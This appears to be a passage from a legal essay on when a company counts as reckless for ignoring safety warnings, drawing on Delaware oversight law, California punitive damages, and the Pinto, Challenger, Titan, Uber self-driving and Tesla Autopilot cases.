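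California has a similar seniority rule for punitive damages. Under section 3294(b) of its Civil Code, a corporation owes them for an employee's act only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally guilty of oppression, fraud or malice, authorized or ratified the wrong, or knew the employee was unfit and employed him or her with conscious disregard for others. A similar rule prevented Judge Barbier from awarding punitive damages against BP.

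The leading case on who is a managing agent is the California Supreme Court's *White v. Ultramar, Inc.* (1999). The court held that a managing agent must exercise substantial independent authority, so that her decisions "ultimately determine corporate policy". The power to hire and fire is not enough. Lorraine Salla, a zone manager, had fired Thomas White, a convenience store worker, after he testified at a former manager's unemployment hearing. She said he had stolen a soda, but a jury found that the firing was retaliation and awarded him $42,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. Salla qualified as a managing agent because she ran eight stores with at least sixty-five employees, and her superiors left most of the running to her.

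A manager with less discretion does not qualify. Proskauer's *CRST, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2017) summarizes a truck-crash case from that year in which a California appeals court held that the trucking company owed no punitive damages on account of its fleet manager, who had no authority to set or change corporate policy.

What counts as making policy is less clear. Justice Stanley Mosk, concurring in *White*, thought Salla had made policy "ad hoc" simply by acting as she did, although she was only a local supervisor. He compared her to a plant manager in an earlier case who knew how badly a tire was damaged and disregarded the company's written repair standards. Mosk considered this an implicit local policy of ignoring the standards. The majority cited the same case for nearly the opposite point, because punitive damages failed there for lack of evidence that managers had discretion to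 depart from the standards.

The disagreement matters to any firm with written safety rules. On Mosk's view, a manager who can override the fire test without consequences sets the company's real policy on fire tests. He warned that a company should not be able to shield itself with a formal policy while giving lower-level employees discretion to depart from it.

### Warnings that never reach the board

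Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can be held liable because warnings did not reach them. But they owe their duty to the company, not to the people its products injure. If they breach it, the claim and any money recovered belong to the company. Shareholders can pursue the claim on the company's behalf only if they show that the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue.

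The duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision by Chancellor William Allen. Directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or if they set one up and consciously failed to monitor it. In either case they must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job, so inattention is not enough. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

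Shareholders' prospects in suits over board oversight improved with the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream. The outbreak killed three people, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying reports that the directors never saw. The court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker and the board had apparently made no good-faith effort to monitor it.

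The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied this reasoning to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed everyone on board. In each crash, software that relied on a single sensor pushed the plane's nose down. The court was deciding whether to dismiss the case, so it had to take the shareholders' allegations as true.

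They alleged that engineers had proposed a safeguard against false sensor readings in 2013, and that managers rejected it because of its cost and the extra pilot training. In 2018 a general manager at the factory wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. When he said that the military had shut down operations over lesser safety problems, his superior allegedly replied that the military "isn't a profit making organization". Some employees' complaints reached senior management, but none reached the board. Boeing's internal safety review body was staffed by middle managers and had no line of communication to the directors.

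Under the Code's rule, this would have helped the company, at least if none of the senior managers who heard of the problems was reckless, but in Delaware it hurt the directors. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn reasoned that if serious warnings reached managers but not the board, the board probably had no system for hearing about airplane safety. The chief executive sent updates, but he chose when to send them and what to include, and after the first crash he assured the board that the fleet was safe. The directors also could not rely on the regulator's certification of the plane, because complying with regulations is not the same as board-level oversight. Zurn also allowed the claim that the directors had ignored the red flag of the first crash. They had decided in February 2019 to delay their own investigation, weeks before the second crash.

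The shareholders still had to show bad faith, and one director's emails helped them do so. After the second crash, he proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality and recalled how another company's board had handled the subject. Zurn held that the allegations already supported an inference of bad faith, but that the court did not need to infer it because the directors' own words confirmed that they knew the board should have had a system for receiving safety information. The case later settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reported.

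The board's ignorance did not protect Boeing from prosecutors either. In January 2021 the company consented to a federal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. The shareholders' complaint alleged that Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about the software, and under the federal rule such employees' state of mind can count as the company's.

### One memo on its way up

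In her memo, the tester reports the fire rate and recommends the $5 switch. Suppose the memo is passed no further than one of five points in the heater company, and the heaters ship without the switch. The tester cannot stop the sale. Everyone above her who reads the memo understands it and either approves the sale or lets it go ahead.

| Last person to read the memo | Federal rule: was the firm reckless? | Code §2.07(1)(c): was the firm reckless? | California: can the reader's conduct support punitive damages? | Delaware: could directors owe the company? |
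|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Doubtful, because she objected and the others did not know | No | No | Yes, if they knowingly had no system for hearing of fire risks |
| Team lead | Yes | No, unless someone senior recklessly tolerated it | Probably not | Same |
| Safety committee | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Same |
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the conduct amounts to malice | Same |
| Board | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the conduct amounts to malice | Yes, if they consciously ignored the warning |

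The customer's family can probably recover compensation in every row of the table, because a reasonable manufacturer acts on its own test reports. The rules mostly affect whether anyone is punished.

The federal rule and the Code differ most over the team lead. He knew of the danger and shipped anyway, so he may be guilty of manslaughter himself. If he is, the company is guilty too under the federal rule, but under the Code it is guilty only if he has enough authority for his decisions to represent company policy.

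Whether the safety committee's knowledge counts as the firm's depends on the committee's powers. If it has the final say on what ships, its decisions look like company policy, whatever its members' job titles. *White* quotes an earlier warning that a firm should not escape liability by giving "crucial policy decisions" to someone with a nonmanagerial title. If the committee only advises, its members resemble the fleet manager in the trucking case. The committee's vote also doesn't establish what any one member knew. Two members may have read the memo while three relied on the summary, so a prosecutor would want to identify one who understood the danger and voted to ship.

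Knowledge is easily attributed to a firm once its chief executive has read a memo warning about an AI system. This gives plaintiffs suing OpenAI good reason to allege that its chief executive personally overrode safety objections. If an offense requires knowledge, an executive who suspects what such a memo contains and asks not to see it risks being found willfully blind.

The Code and California's statute both give a company some reason to keep bad news from going above the team lead. Their defenders can answer that it is unfair to convict a whole company, or punish its shareholders, because of one disobedient employee. That argument is persuasive when the leadership has tried to prevent the wrong, but much less so when the leadership has arranged not to hear about it. Managers who knowingly make such an arrangement may, however, be reckless for that reason.

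The federal rule gives a company less reason to keep warnings from senior executives, because a team lead's knowledge counts as much as the chief executive's. But a company can still benefit by not testing, so that nobody learns of the danger. The rule also gives a careful company no general defense when an employee disobeys instructions.

Only Delaware's rule directly penalizes directors for staying uninformed. It also makes the other rules more effective, because if directors set up a proper reporting system, the memo reaches them, and they can't ignore it without exposing the company to a finding of recklessness. But the rule covers only bad faith, is strongest for dangers central to the business, and depends on shareholders willing to sue. If the chief executive owns all the shares, there may be nobody to bring the claim.

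## When have ignored warnings and dissenting engineers shown recklessness?

Ford's vice presidents knew about the Pinto's crash tests before they put the car on sale, so the warnings had reached senior management. The evidence is less clear for the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986, because the officials who gave the final approval did not know that their contractor's engineers opposed the launch. The chief executive of the company that operated the submersible *Titan* spent years rejecting warnings about it before it imploded in 2023 with him on board. Courts ruled on Ford's state of mind, but the main findings on the other two disasters come from official inquiries, whose task was to explain the accidents.

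### The Ford Pinto

On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway, with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw beside her, when the car stalled in the middle lane. A Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The Pinto's fuel tank ruptured and the car filled with flames. Gray died a few days later, and Grimshaw survived with severe burns. A jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge told him to accept $3.5 million in punitive damages or face a new trial. A California appeals court upheld the smaller award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Justice Tamura's opinion sets out the evidence in the light most favorable to the plaintiffs, as an appeals court must when reviewing a jury's verdict.

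Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Its styling left room for the fuel tank only behind the rear axle, with nine or ten inches of crush space, far less than in any other American car. When Ford's engineers hit prototypes from behind at 21 miles per hour, the tanks leaked more fuel than a proposed federal standard would have allowed. When they crashed a production Pinto into a fixed barrier at the same speed, a bolt head punctured the tank. The remedies they tested worked. A tank with a rubber bladder inside survived at 21 miles per hour, a reinforced rear structure at 20, and a tank mounted above the axle at 31.

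The remedies were cheap. Side members, cross members, a smooth axle housing, a better bumper and eight more inches of crush space would have cost, per car:

$2.40 + $1.80 + $2.10 + $2.60 + $6.40 = $15.30

These changes would have kept the tank safe when a car the size of the Galaxie hit it at 34 to 38 miles per hour, so they might well have saved Gray.

Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash tests, testified that the company's top managers went ahead although they knew the tank could rupture at low speed and the fixes cost little. The engineer who succeeded him admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command. Copp also described two senior engineers who shared his concern but told him they were powerless to change the design. Ford argued that these two were not managers, so their knowledge should not count against the company. Tamura answered that the engineers had either asked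 management for a redesign or not bothered because they knew its attitude, and that managers had made the decision in either case. The second half of that answer is weak, because managers who were never asked for a redesign did not refuse one. But the plaintiffs did not depend on it, because Copp said that one vice president had admitted knowing the results, and another had chaired a meeting where they were discussed.

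The court held that this was enough for malice, meaning conscious disregard of the probability that customers would be hurt. Ford had objected that the trial judge told jurors to consider the "possible results" of its conduct. It argued that this standard would condemn nearly every design, because a safer one is almost always possible. Tamura agreed that the judge should have said "probable" but thought the error harmless, since the plaintiffs had argued throughout that injury was a virtual certainty. The court also refused to require clear and convincing evidence. California's legislature has since added that requirement, along with the word "despicable", so a plaintiff with the same evidence would find malice harder to prove today.

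In a 1973 memo, Ford employees compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with a dollar value for the deaths and injuries avoided. Popular accounts use the memo to claim that Ford found it cheaper to let customers burn than to repair the Pinto. In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz explained that Ford had prepared it for federal regulators, to argue against a proposed rule. It covered cars in general and concerned leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It also came a year after Gray's death, so it cannot show what anyone was thinking when Ford sold her the car. Schwartz found far fewer deaths in rear-end Pinto fires than people had alleged, as WardsAuto has reported.

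Tamura's opinion quotes a different document, exhibit 125, which managers discussed at a meeting in April 1971. In it, Ford's engineers estimated the cost of meeting the proposed federal standards. They recommended waiting until 1976 to add bladders or protective "flak suits" to the affected cars, which would save $10.9 million on the 1974 and 1975 models. The passage he quotes assigns no dollar value to a life. Tamura wrote that Ford had weighed "human lives and limbs against corporate profits", which is a fair description of the effect but goes beyond the engineers' words. Exhibit 125 is still damaging because it shows that six months before Ford built Gray's car, a vice president took part in a discussion of crash tests, remedies and the money to be saved by delay. Schwartz's correction removes the most lurid charge against Ford but does not affect this evidence.

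In 1980 a jury in Winamac, Indiana, acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over three deaths in another Pinto. Ford had the trial moved there from Elkhart because, according to Epstein, it feared local prejudice.

### *Challenger*

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's booster rockets under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each booster came in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping at each joint. On January 28, 1986, a joint failed on Challenger and the seven astronauts died. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, to find out why.

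Engineers had objected to the joint years before the shuttle first flew. A 1977 test showed that it opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, drafted two memos that his branch chief signed. The first, in 1978, said that a proper seal was needed to prevent hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", and the second, in 1979, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either. From 1981 onward, crews recovering used boosters found that hot gas had eroded O-rings, which the designers had never expected. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as one with no dependable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

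The warnings became more specific in 1985. In January a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest launch so far, and hot gas got past primary seals and left jet-black soot. Thiokol then tested how quickly a compressed O-ring springs back to close a gap. At 100 degrees it never lost contact with the metal. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it still had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. On July 31 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, that if a primary seal failed in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the backup held. If the backup failed, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force, but in October Robert Ebeling, another manager there, began a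 report on the group's lack of support with the word "HELP!" and wrote, "This is a red flag."

On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by telephone that the shuttle should not fly with its O-rings below 53 degrees. The forecast for the launch was about 26 degrees. Lund presented the recommendation himself. George Hardy, a senior Marshall official, said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that under such a rule they might have to wait until April. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was taking them "away from goodness".

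Thiokol's people left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay, using sketches and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call at about 11 p.m. to recommend launching and faxed its reasons. The managers conceded that the cold was a concern, but argued that the primary O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the backup was in position if the primary failed. NASA had ruled out relying on the backup three years earlier, in its own classification.

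None of this reached the three officials with authority over the launch. Mulloy spoke to one of them, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11:30 that night about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the O-rings. He testified that he considered the matter resolved and one to be handled at his own level. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, replied that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

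#### What the flight records showed

In deciding whether cold mattered, the managers looked only at the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage. Those launches ranged from 53 to 75 degrees, with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage, and the pattern was plain. Damage had occurred on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was:

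(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

That is about 1 in 300. The figure makes the pattern look somewhat clearer than it was before the accident, because the Commission chose the dividing line afterward. But anyone with the flight records could have done the calculation that night, and neither NASA nor Thiokol ever did. This failure looks like negligence, since the managers had the facts but did not understand what they meant.

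#### Two accounts of the managers' minds

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk, apparently because they had got away with it before. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. That wording leaves open whether they were reckless or negligent.

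The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA staff had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives or broken their own rules to keep to a schedule. Each time they found damage, they analyzed it, decided that it was within a safe margin and flew again, so only worse damage would alarm them the next time. Over several years, they came to treat erosion that had once shocked them as routine, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

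The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ over what the managers believed, and therefore over the legal label. If the managers knew the launch could end in disaster, as a man playing Russian roulette knows that one chamber is loaded, they were reckless, because meeting a customer's wishes could hardly justify the risk. If Vaughan is right, so many earlier flights had returned safely that the managers no longer believed the launch was dangerous. Under the Model Penal Code they would then be negligent, perhaps criminally so. A civil court using section 500 of the Restatement could still call them reckless, because they knew about the soot, the cold-temperature tests and the engineers' advice.

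The Commission's finding about the customer shows that the managers had a bad reason for running the risk, which matters to whether the risk was justified. It is weaker evidence that they knew the risk was substantial, because people under pressure often talk themselves into believing that a danger is small. NASA's habit of calling the erosion "acceptable" is similarly ambiguous. NASA could have meant that failure was very unlikely, or that a real chance of failure was worth taking. Only the second meaning amounts to awareness of a substantial risk.

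The four managers may not all have been in the same state of mind. Mason pointed to tests in which O-rings had sealed even with large pieces cut out of them, so he had some basis for thinking the danger remote. Lund, by contrast, recalled that before the managers conferred, he had thought "we just don't know how much further we can go" below the earlier temperatures. He changed his mind because Thiokol could not prove that the motor would fail, although the usual practice was to make the contractor prove that it would work. Nothing he described had reduced his uncertainty. Simons suggests that people who know they have no idea how large a deadly risk is can count as aware of it. If so, Lund comes closest to recklessness on his own testimony.

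### The *Titan*

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with a carbon-fiber hull. On June 18, 2023, the hull gave way at a depth of about 3,350 meters, killing all five people aboard, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote a critical report on the vessel in 2018. The company fired him, and he made a whistleblower complaint to the federal workplace safety agency. In the litigation that followed, he alleged that OceanGate had not scanned the hull for flaws and that the viewport's manufacturer would certify it only to 1,300 meters, about a third of the depth of the wreck. He repeated his concerns under oath at U.S. Coast Guard hearings in September 2024. Also in 2018, specialists in the Marine Technology Society addressed a letter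 to Rush warning that his experimental approach could end in catastrophe and urging him to have the vessel independently certified, which he never did.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the deaths preventable. Its investigators listed among the primary causes a "toxic workplace environment" in which OceanGate used firings and threats of firing to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. Deliso's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (2025) reports that Rush also threatened critics with lawsuits. The investigators thought the workplace agency missed a chance to intervene by not looking into the whistleblower complaint in time.

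The 2018 warnings would have been hard for a prosecutor to rely on because they concerned a different hull. OceanGate took that hull out of service in 2019 after it was damaged, and in 2021 built the one that later imploded. Lochridge's criticisms of particular parts therefore prove little about the second hull. He and the outside experts also made the broader complaint that OceanGate was not testing its work properly, which applied to both hulls. The submersible's sensors provide better evidence of what Rush knew. After an incident on its eightieth dive, in 2022, the strain readings from the hull shifted. OceanGate went on diving, then left the *Titan* outdoors through a Canadian winter before its fatal eighty-eighth dive.

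Whether those readings show negligence or recklessness depends on how Rush understood them. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) faults the company's analysis of the data. Rush was negligent if he studied the data and honestly misread it, but reckless if he saw that it might mean a damaged hull and dived anyway. The Coast Guard's statement that he was able to "completely ignore vital inspections" is consistent with either, since a person may ignore an inspection out of confidence or out of fear of the result.

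Rush's best defense would have been that he was on board, which suggests that he thought the danger was small. But some people knowingly take large risks with their own lives, and they may still be reckless about their passengers. Rush also couldn't have relied easily on his passengers' consent. The Coast Guard found that he had made sustained efforts to portray the *Titan* as indestructible, and passengers can't agree to a danger that someone has hidden from them.

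According to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*, the Marine Board concluded that Rush had "exhibited negligence" that contributed to four deaths, and said it would have passed the case to the Justice Department if he had lived. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) said he would likely have faced charges, while GeekWire wrote only of a referral for criminal investigation, which leaves the decision to prosecutors. Negligence could have been enough to convict him, because a federal statute makes it a crime for a ship's captain or pilot to cause a death by negligence, and courts have accepted ordinary negligence as sufficient. Federal law bars the board's findings from evidence in civil suits, so the victims' families would have to prove the same facts through witnesses and documents.

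### What gives a warning weight

| | Pinto | *Challenger* | *Titan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific was the warning? | Tanks ruptured in rear impacts at 21 miles per hour | No launch below 53 degrees, but no estimate of the risk | Specific about the first hull, general about testing and certification |
| Who gave it? | Crash-test engineers | Booster engineers, including a seal specialist | The operations director and outside specialists |
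| Who was the most senior person to receive it? | Vice presidents | Vice presidents at the contractor, but not the top launch officials | The chief executive |
| Did test data support it? | Yes | Yes, once someone counted the undamaged flights | Strain readings shifted a year before the implosion |
| What would it have cost to act? | $15.30 a car or less | A wait for warmer weather, or a longer delay to redesign the joint | Independent testing, and perhaps the whole design |
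| What was the reply? | Postponement to save money | A written case for launching | Dismissal and threats |

These features help to prove different parts of recklessness. The first and third help to prove awareness. A specific warning to a senior person leaves little doubt about what he knew, but he can say he took a vague one for routine complaints. Ray's memos from the 1970s were specific enough, but they don't prove what the managers knew in 1986 unless those managers had read them.

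A warner's expertise and supporting data make it harder for the recipient to claim that he didn't believe the warning. Boisjoly had personally inspected the blackened joints, so Thiokol's managers could not dismiss him as an outsider. But he had no figure for the risk. It would be wrong to hold this against him, since he had been asking for the relevant data since October, and a company that doesn't give its engineers the tests they need should not benefit from their uncertainty. The uncertainty still helps the managers on the narrow question of what they believed.

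Whether a risk was justified depends partly on the burden of avoiding it. Ford's position was weak because the remedy was cheap and its engineers had already shown that it worked. At Marshall, the burden depended on how one understood the request. Waiting a day or two for warmer weather was a small burden with seven lives at risk. Mulloy was thinking of a permanent rule that might ground the shuttle until spring, which was a greater burden, though still not obviously too great. Repeating the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon would also have been a very small burden.

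The reply to a warning is often the best evidence of what the recipient believed. A reply that addresses the engineer's actual points is more likely to be honest than one that changes the subject. Thiokol's fax falls between the two. Thiokol gave technical reasons before the launch, which counts in its favor, but it relied on a backup seal that NASA no longer trusted and did not address the test at 50 degrees. Firing the critic leaves the warning unanswered. It may mean that the chief executive feared the critic was right, or only that he was sure the critic was wrong and was tired of hearing from him.

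### Why an overruled objection is not enough

Any large engineering project produces objections, and managers must overrule some of them to finish it. Boisjoly accepted this, telling the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide, and that he had felt there was no point in doing more.

Hindsight also makes an objection look more telling than it was. Suppose that 10 launches in every 1,000 have a fatal fault, and that engineers object before 9 of those 10. Suppose they also object before 99 of the 990 sound launches. A manager who hears an objection then faces this chance that the launch will end in disaster:

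9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 8 percent

Investigators always begin with one of the 9 launches that failed after engineers objected, rather than one of the 99 sound launches they also objected to. If the engineers were more nervous and objected before half of the sound launches, the chance of failure after an objection would be only 9 ÷ (9 + 495), or a little under 2 percent. A manager who knows that a particular engineer objects to everything has some reason to discount that engineer's next objection.

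These figures show that an objection should prompt an inquiry, and that a jury needs to know what came of it. They do not excuse a manager who ignores the objection, because even a 2 percent chance of killing a crew is high, and 8 percent is enormous. If the manager had the data checked, consulted another competent person and wrote down why he disagreed, he may have been wrong without being reckless. If he understood the objection, had no answer to it and went ahead because delay was inconvenient, the objection is strong evidence against him.

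## What do the automated-driving cases show?

Seven Uber executives and lawyers received a written warning about the company's self-driving test cars five days before one of the cars killed a pedestrian. Even so, no court or prosecutor found Uber reckless. In a suit over a 2019 crash, a federal jury ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, although it put most of the blame on the driver. Both companies put an imperfect automated system on public roads and relied on a person to watch it.

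### The warning at Uber

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing-operations group of Uber's self-driving unit, emailed seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, who ran the unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice president for software. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the backup drivers' behavior or the technology. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) made the email public that December.

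He wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that "we shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles", according to passages quoted by Packt, a technology publisher. He had also reported a near-crash in November 2017 and urged the team to investigate, but was told that such incidents "happen all of the time". The Verge (2018) reported that he thought several drivers had not been properly vetted or trained, and that he asked Uber to return to two drivers per car.

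On the night of March 18, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was alone in the car.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

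Even then the car did not brake hard. The engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, with no alert to the driver when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

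These choices were easier to defend if an attentive person sat behind the wheel. The NTSB calculated that such a person would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Whether Uber was reckless therefore depends heavily on what its managers knew about their drivers.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's self-driving unit caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The real number of violators was probably higher, because supervisors seldom checked the in-car videos of drivers unless someone had reported an infraction. In the autumn of 2017, Uber nevertheless cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber said a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for the driver to do alone. The NTSB found that the change also removed a safeguard, since a second person could have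 spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to look up. Vasquez looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

Uber had run cars with two people before, and it did so again when it resumed testing that December. By then it had also made the Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own software. American courts generally don't let jurors treat such later changes as proof of fault, but if the firm denies that a precaution was feasible, plaintiffs can use the changes to show that it was.

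### Why nobody found Uber reckless

No court considered the question. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so no civil jury weighed Miller's email. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, decided whether to charge the company. Polk (2019) wrote in a letter of March 4 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the corporation, but did not give reasons.

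She saw no basis for charging Uber with a crime of recklessness or with negligent homicide, which is also a crime in Arizona, so doubts about what the managers had noticed cannot fully explain her conclusion. One can only infer her other reasons, but a prosecutor would have faced several difficulties.

Miller's email was specific about the drivers, but it left only five days to act. That was enough time to ground the cars but perhaps not to investigate his claims. A prosecutor would also have had to prove that a senior recipient read and understood the email. His report on the near-crash came earlier, but it concerned a single incident.

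The recipients could also have said they thought Miller was exaggerating. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode over about eighteen months. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car hit something in only two. Miller's account implies about fourteen damaged cars in February 2018 alone. The counts may differ because the NTSB excluded cars under manual control. Still, an executive who had seen only the lower count might honestly have believed that other drivers were mostly to blame.

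None of those incidents had killed anyone, either. An executive might have expected only dented bumpers, much as the heater company's owner might know about a sharp edge but not about the fire. That defense is weaker for Uber, because anyone who understands that a car hits things at 45 miles per hour should realize that it may hit a person.

Knowledge of the danger may also have been spread among different people. Supervisors knew that drivers used their phones, engineers knew that the car would not brake hard in some emergencies, and managers had decided to remove the second crew member. If nobody put these facts together, a prosecutor could not easily have shown that any one person was reckless. There would have been a stronger case against whoever cut the crew to one, if that person knew how much depended on the driver and how often drivers looked away.

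Finally, jurors might have blamed Vasquez instead. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. But the agency investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign fault, and it published these findings eight months after Polk's letter.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Arizona defines endangerment as recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. The criminal law therefore treated the driver as reckless in Herzberg's death, but not the people who had designed her job.

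Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car without a colleague, "it was not a question of if but when". The defense also said that she had been looking at a work messaging program while a television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB instead found that she had been distracted by her personal phone, which she had placed at the bottom of the center console. If the defense was right, Uber's messages helped to distract her, but after her plea no jury had to decide which account was correct.

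### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead, and Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive while using it. McGee dropped his phone and looked for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died and he was badly injured.

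Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in federal court in Miami, arguing mainly that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately about Autopilot's limits. They said the design was defective because the car let McGee use Autopilot on a road it was not built for and did too little to make him watch the road. Tesla answered that McGee was entirely to blame. It said that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and that it had never offered the system as a substitute for a driver's attention.

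Several events before 2019 had pointed to the same danger. In 2016 a driver using Autopilot died when his Model S hit a semitrailer in Florida. The NTSB attributed the crash partly to his inattention and overreliance on the automation. It then recommended that six manufacturers, including Tesla, find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged and "alert the driver when engagement is lacking". This warning was more specific than most because it identified both the hazard and the remedy, and it came well over a year before the Key Largo crash. An executive could have disagreed with the recommendation but could hardly have claimed that the problem was unforeseen.

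According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to exclude evidence of other Autopilot crashes, which Tesla considered too different to be relevant. Such evidence helps plaintiffs because it suggests that the design is dangerous and that the company had learned of the danger. But the judge also called the plaintiffs "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking some statements out of context. Isolated quotations are unreliable evidence of what a company believed, especially when it was also telling drivers to pay attention.

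Before trial, Judge Bloom allowed the claim for punitive damages to go ahead because a jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and maximize profit. She did not decide whether Tesla had done so.

#### What the jury found

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Hoodline (2026) puts the total compensation at $129 million. Tesla owed only its own share, plus all of the punitive damages:

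$129 million × 0.33 ≈ $43 million (compensation)

$43 million + $200 million = $243 million (total)

To award punitive damages, the jurors needed clear and convincing evidence of at least gross negligence, which in Florida covers "conscious disregard or indifference". Because either was enough, some jurors may have thought that Tesla's leaders knew people would die and went ahead, while others may have thought only that the leaders did not care enough to find out. Not caring enough to find out would not meet the Model Penal Code's standard for recklessness, so the verdict does not show that Tesla would have been guilty of reckless homicide.

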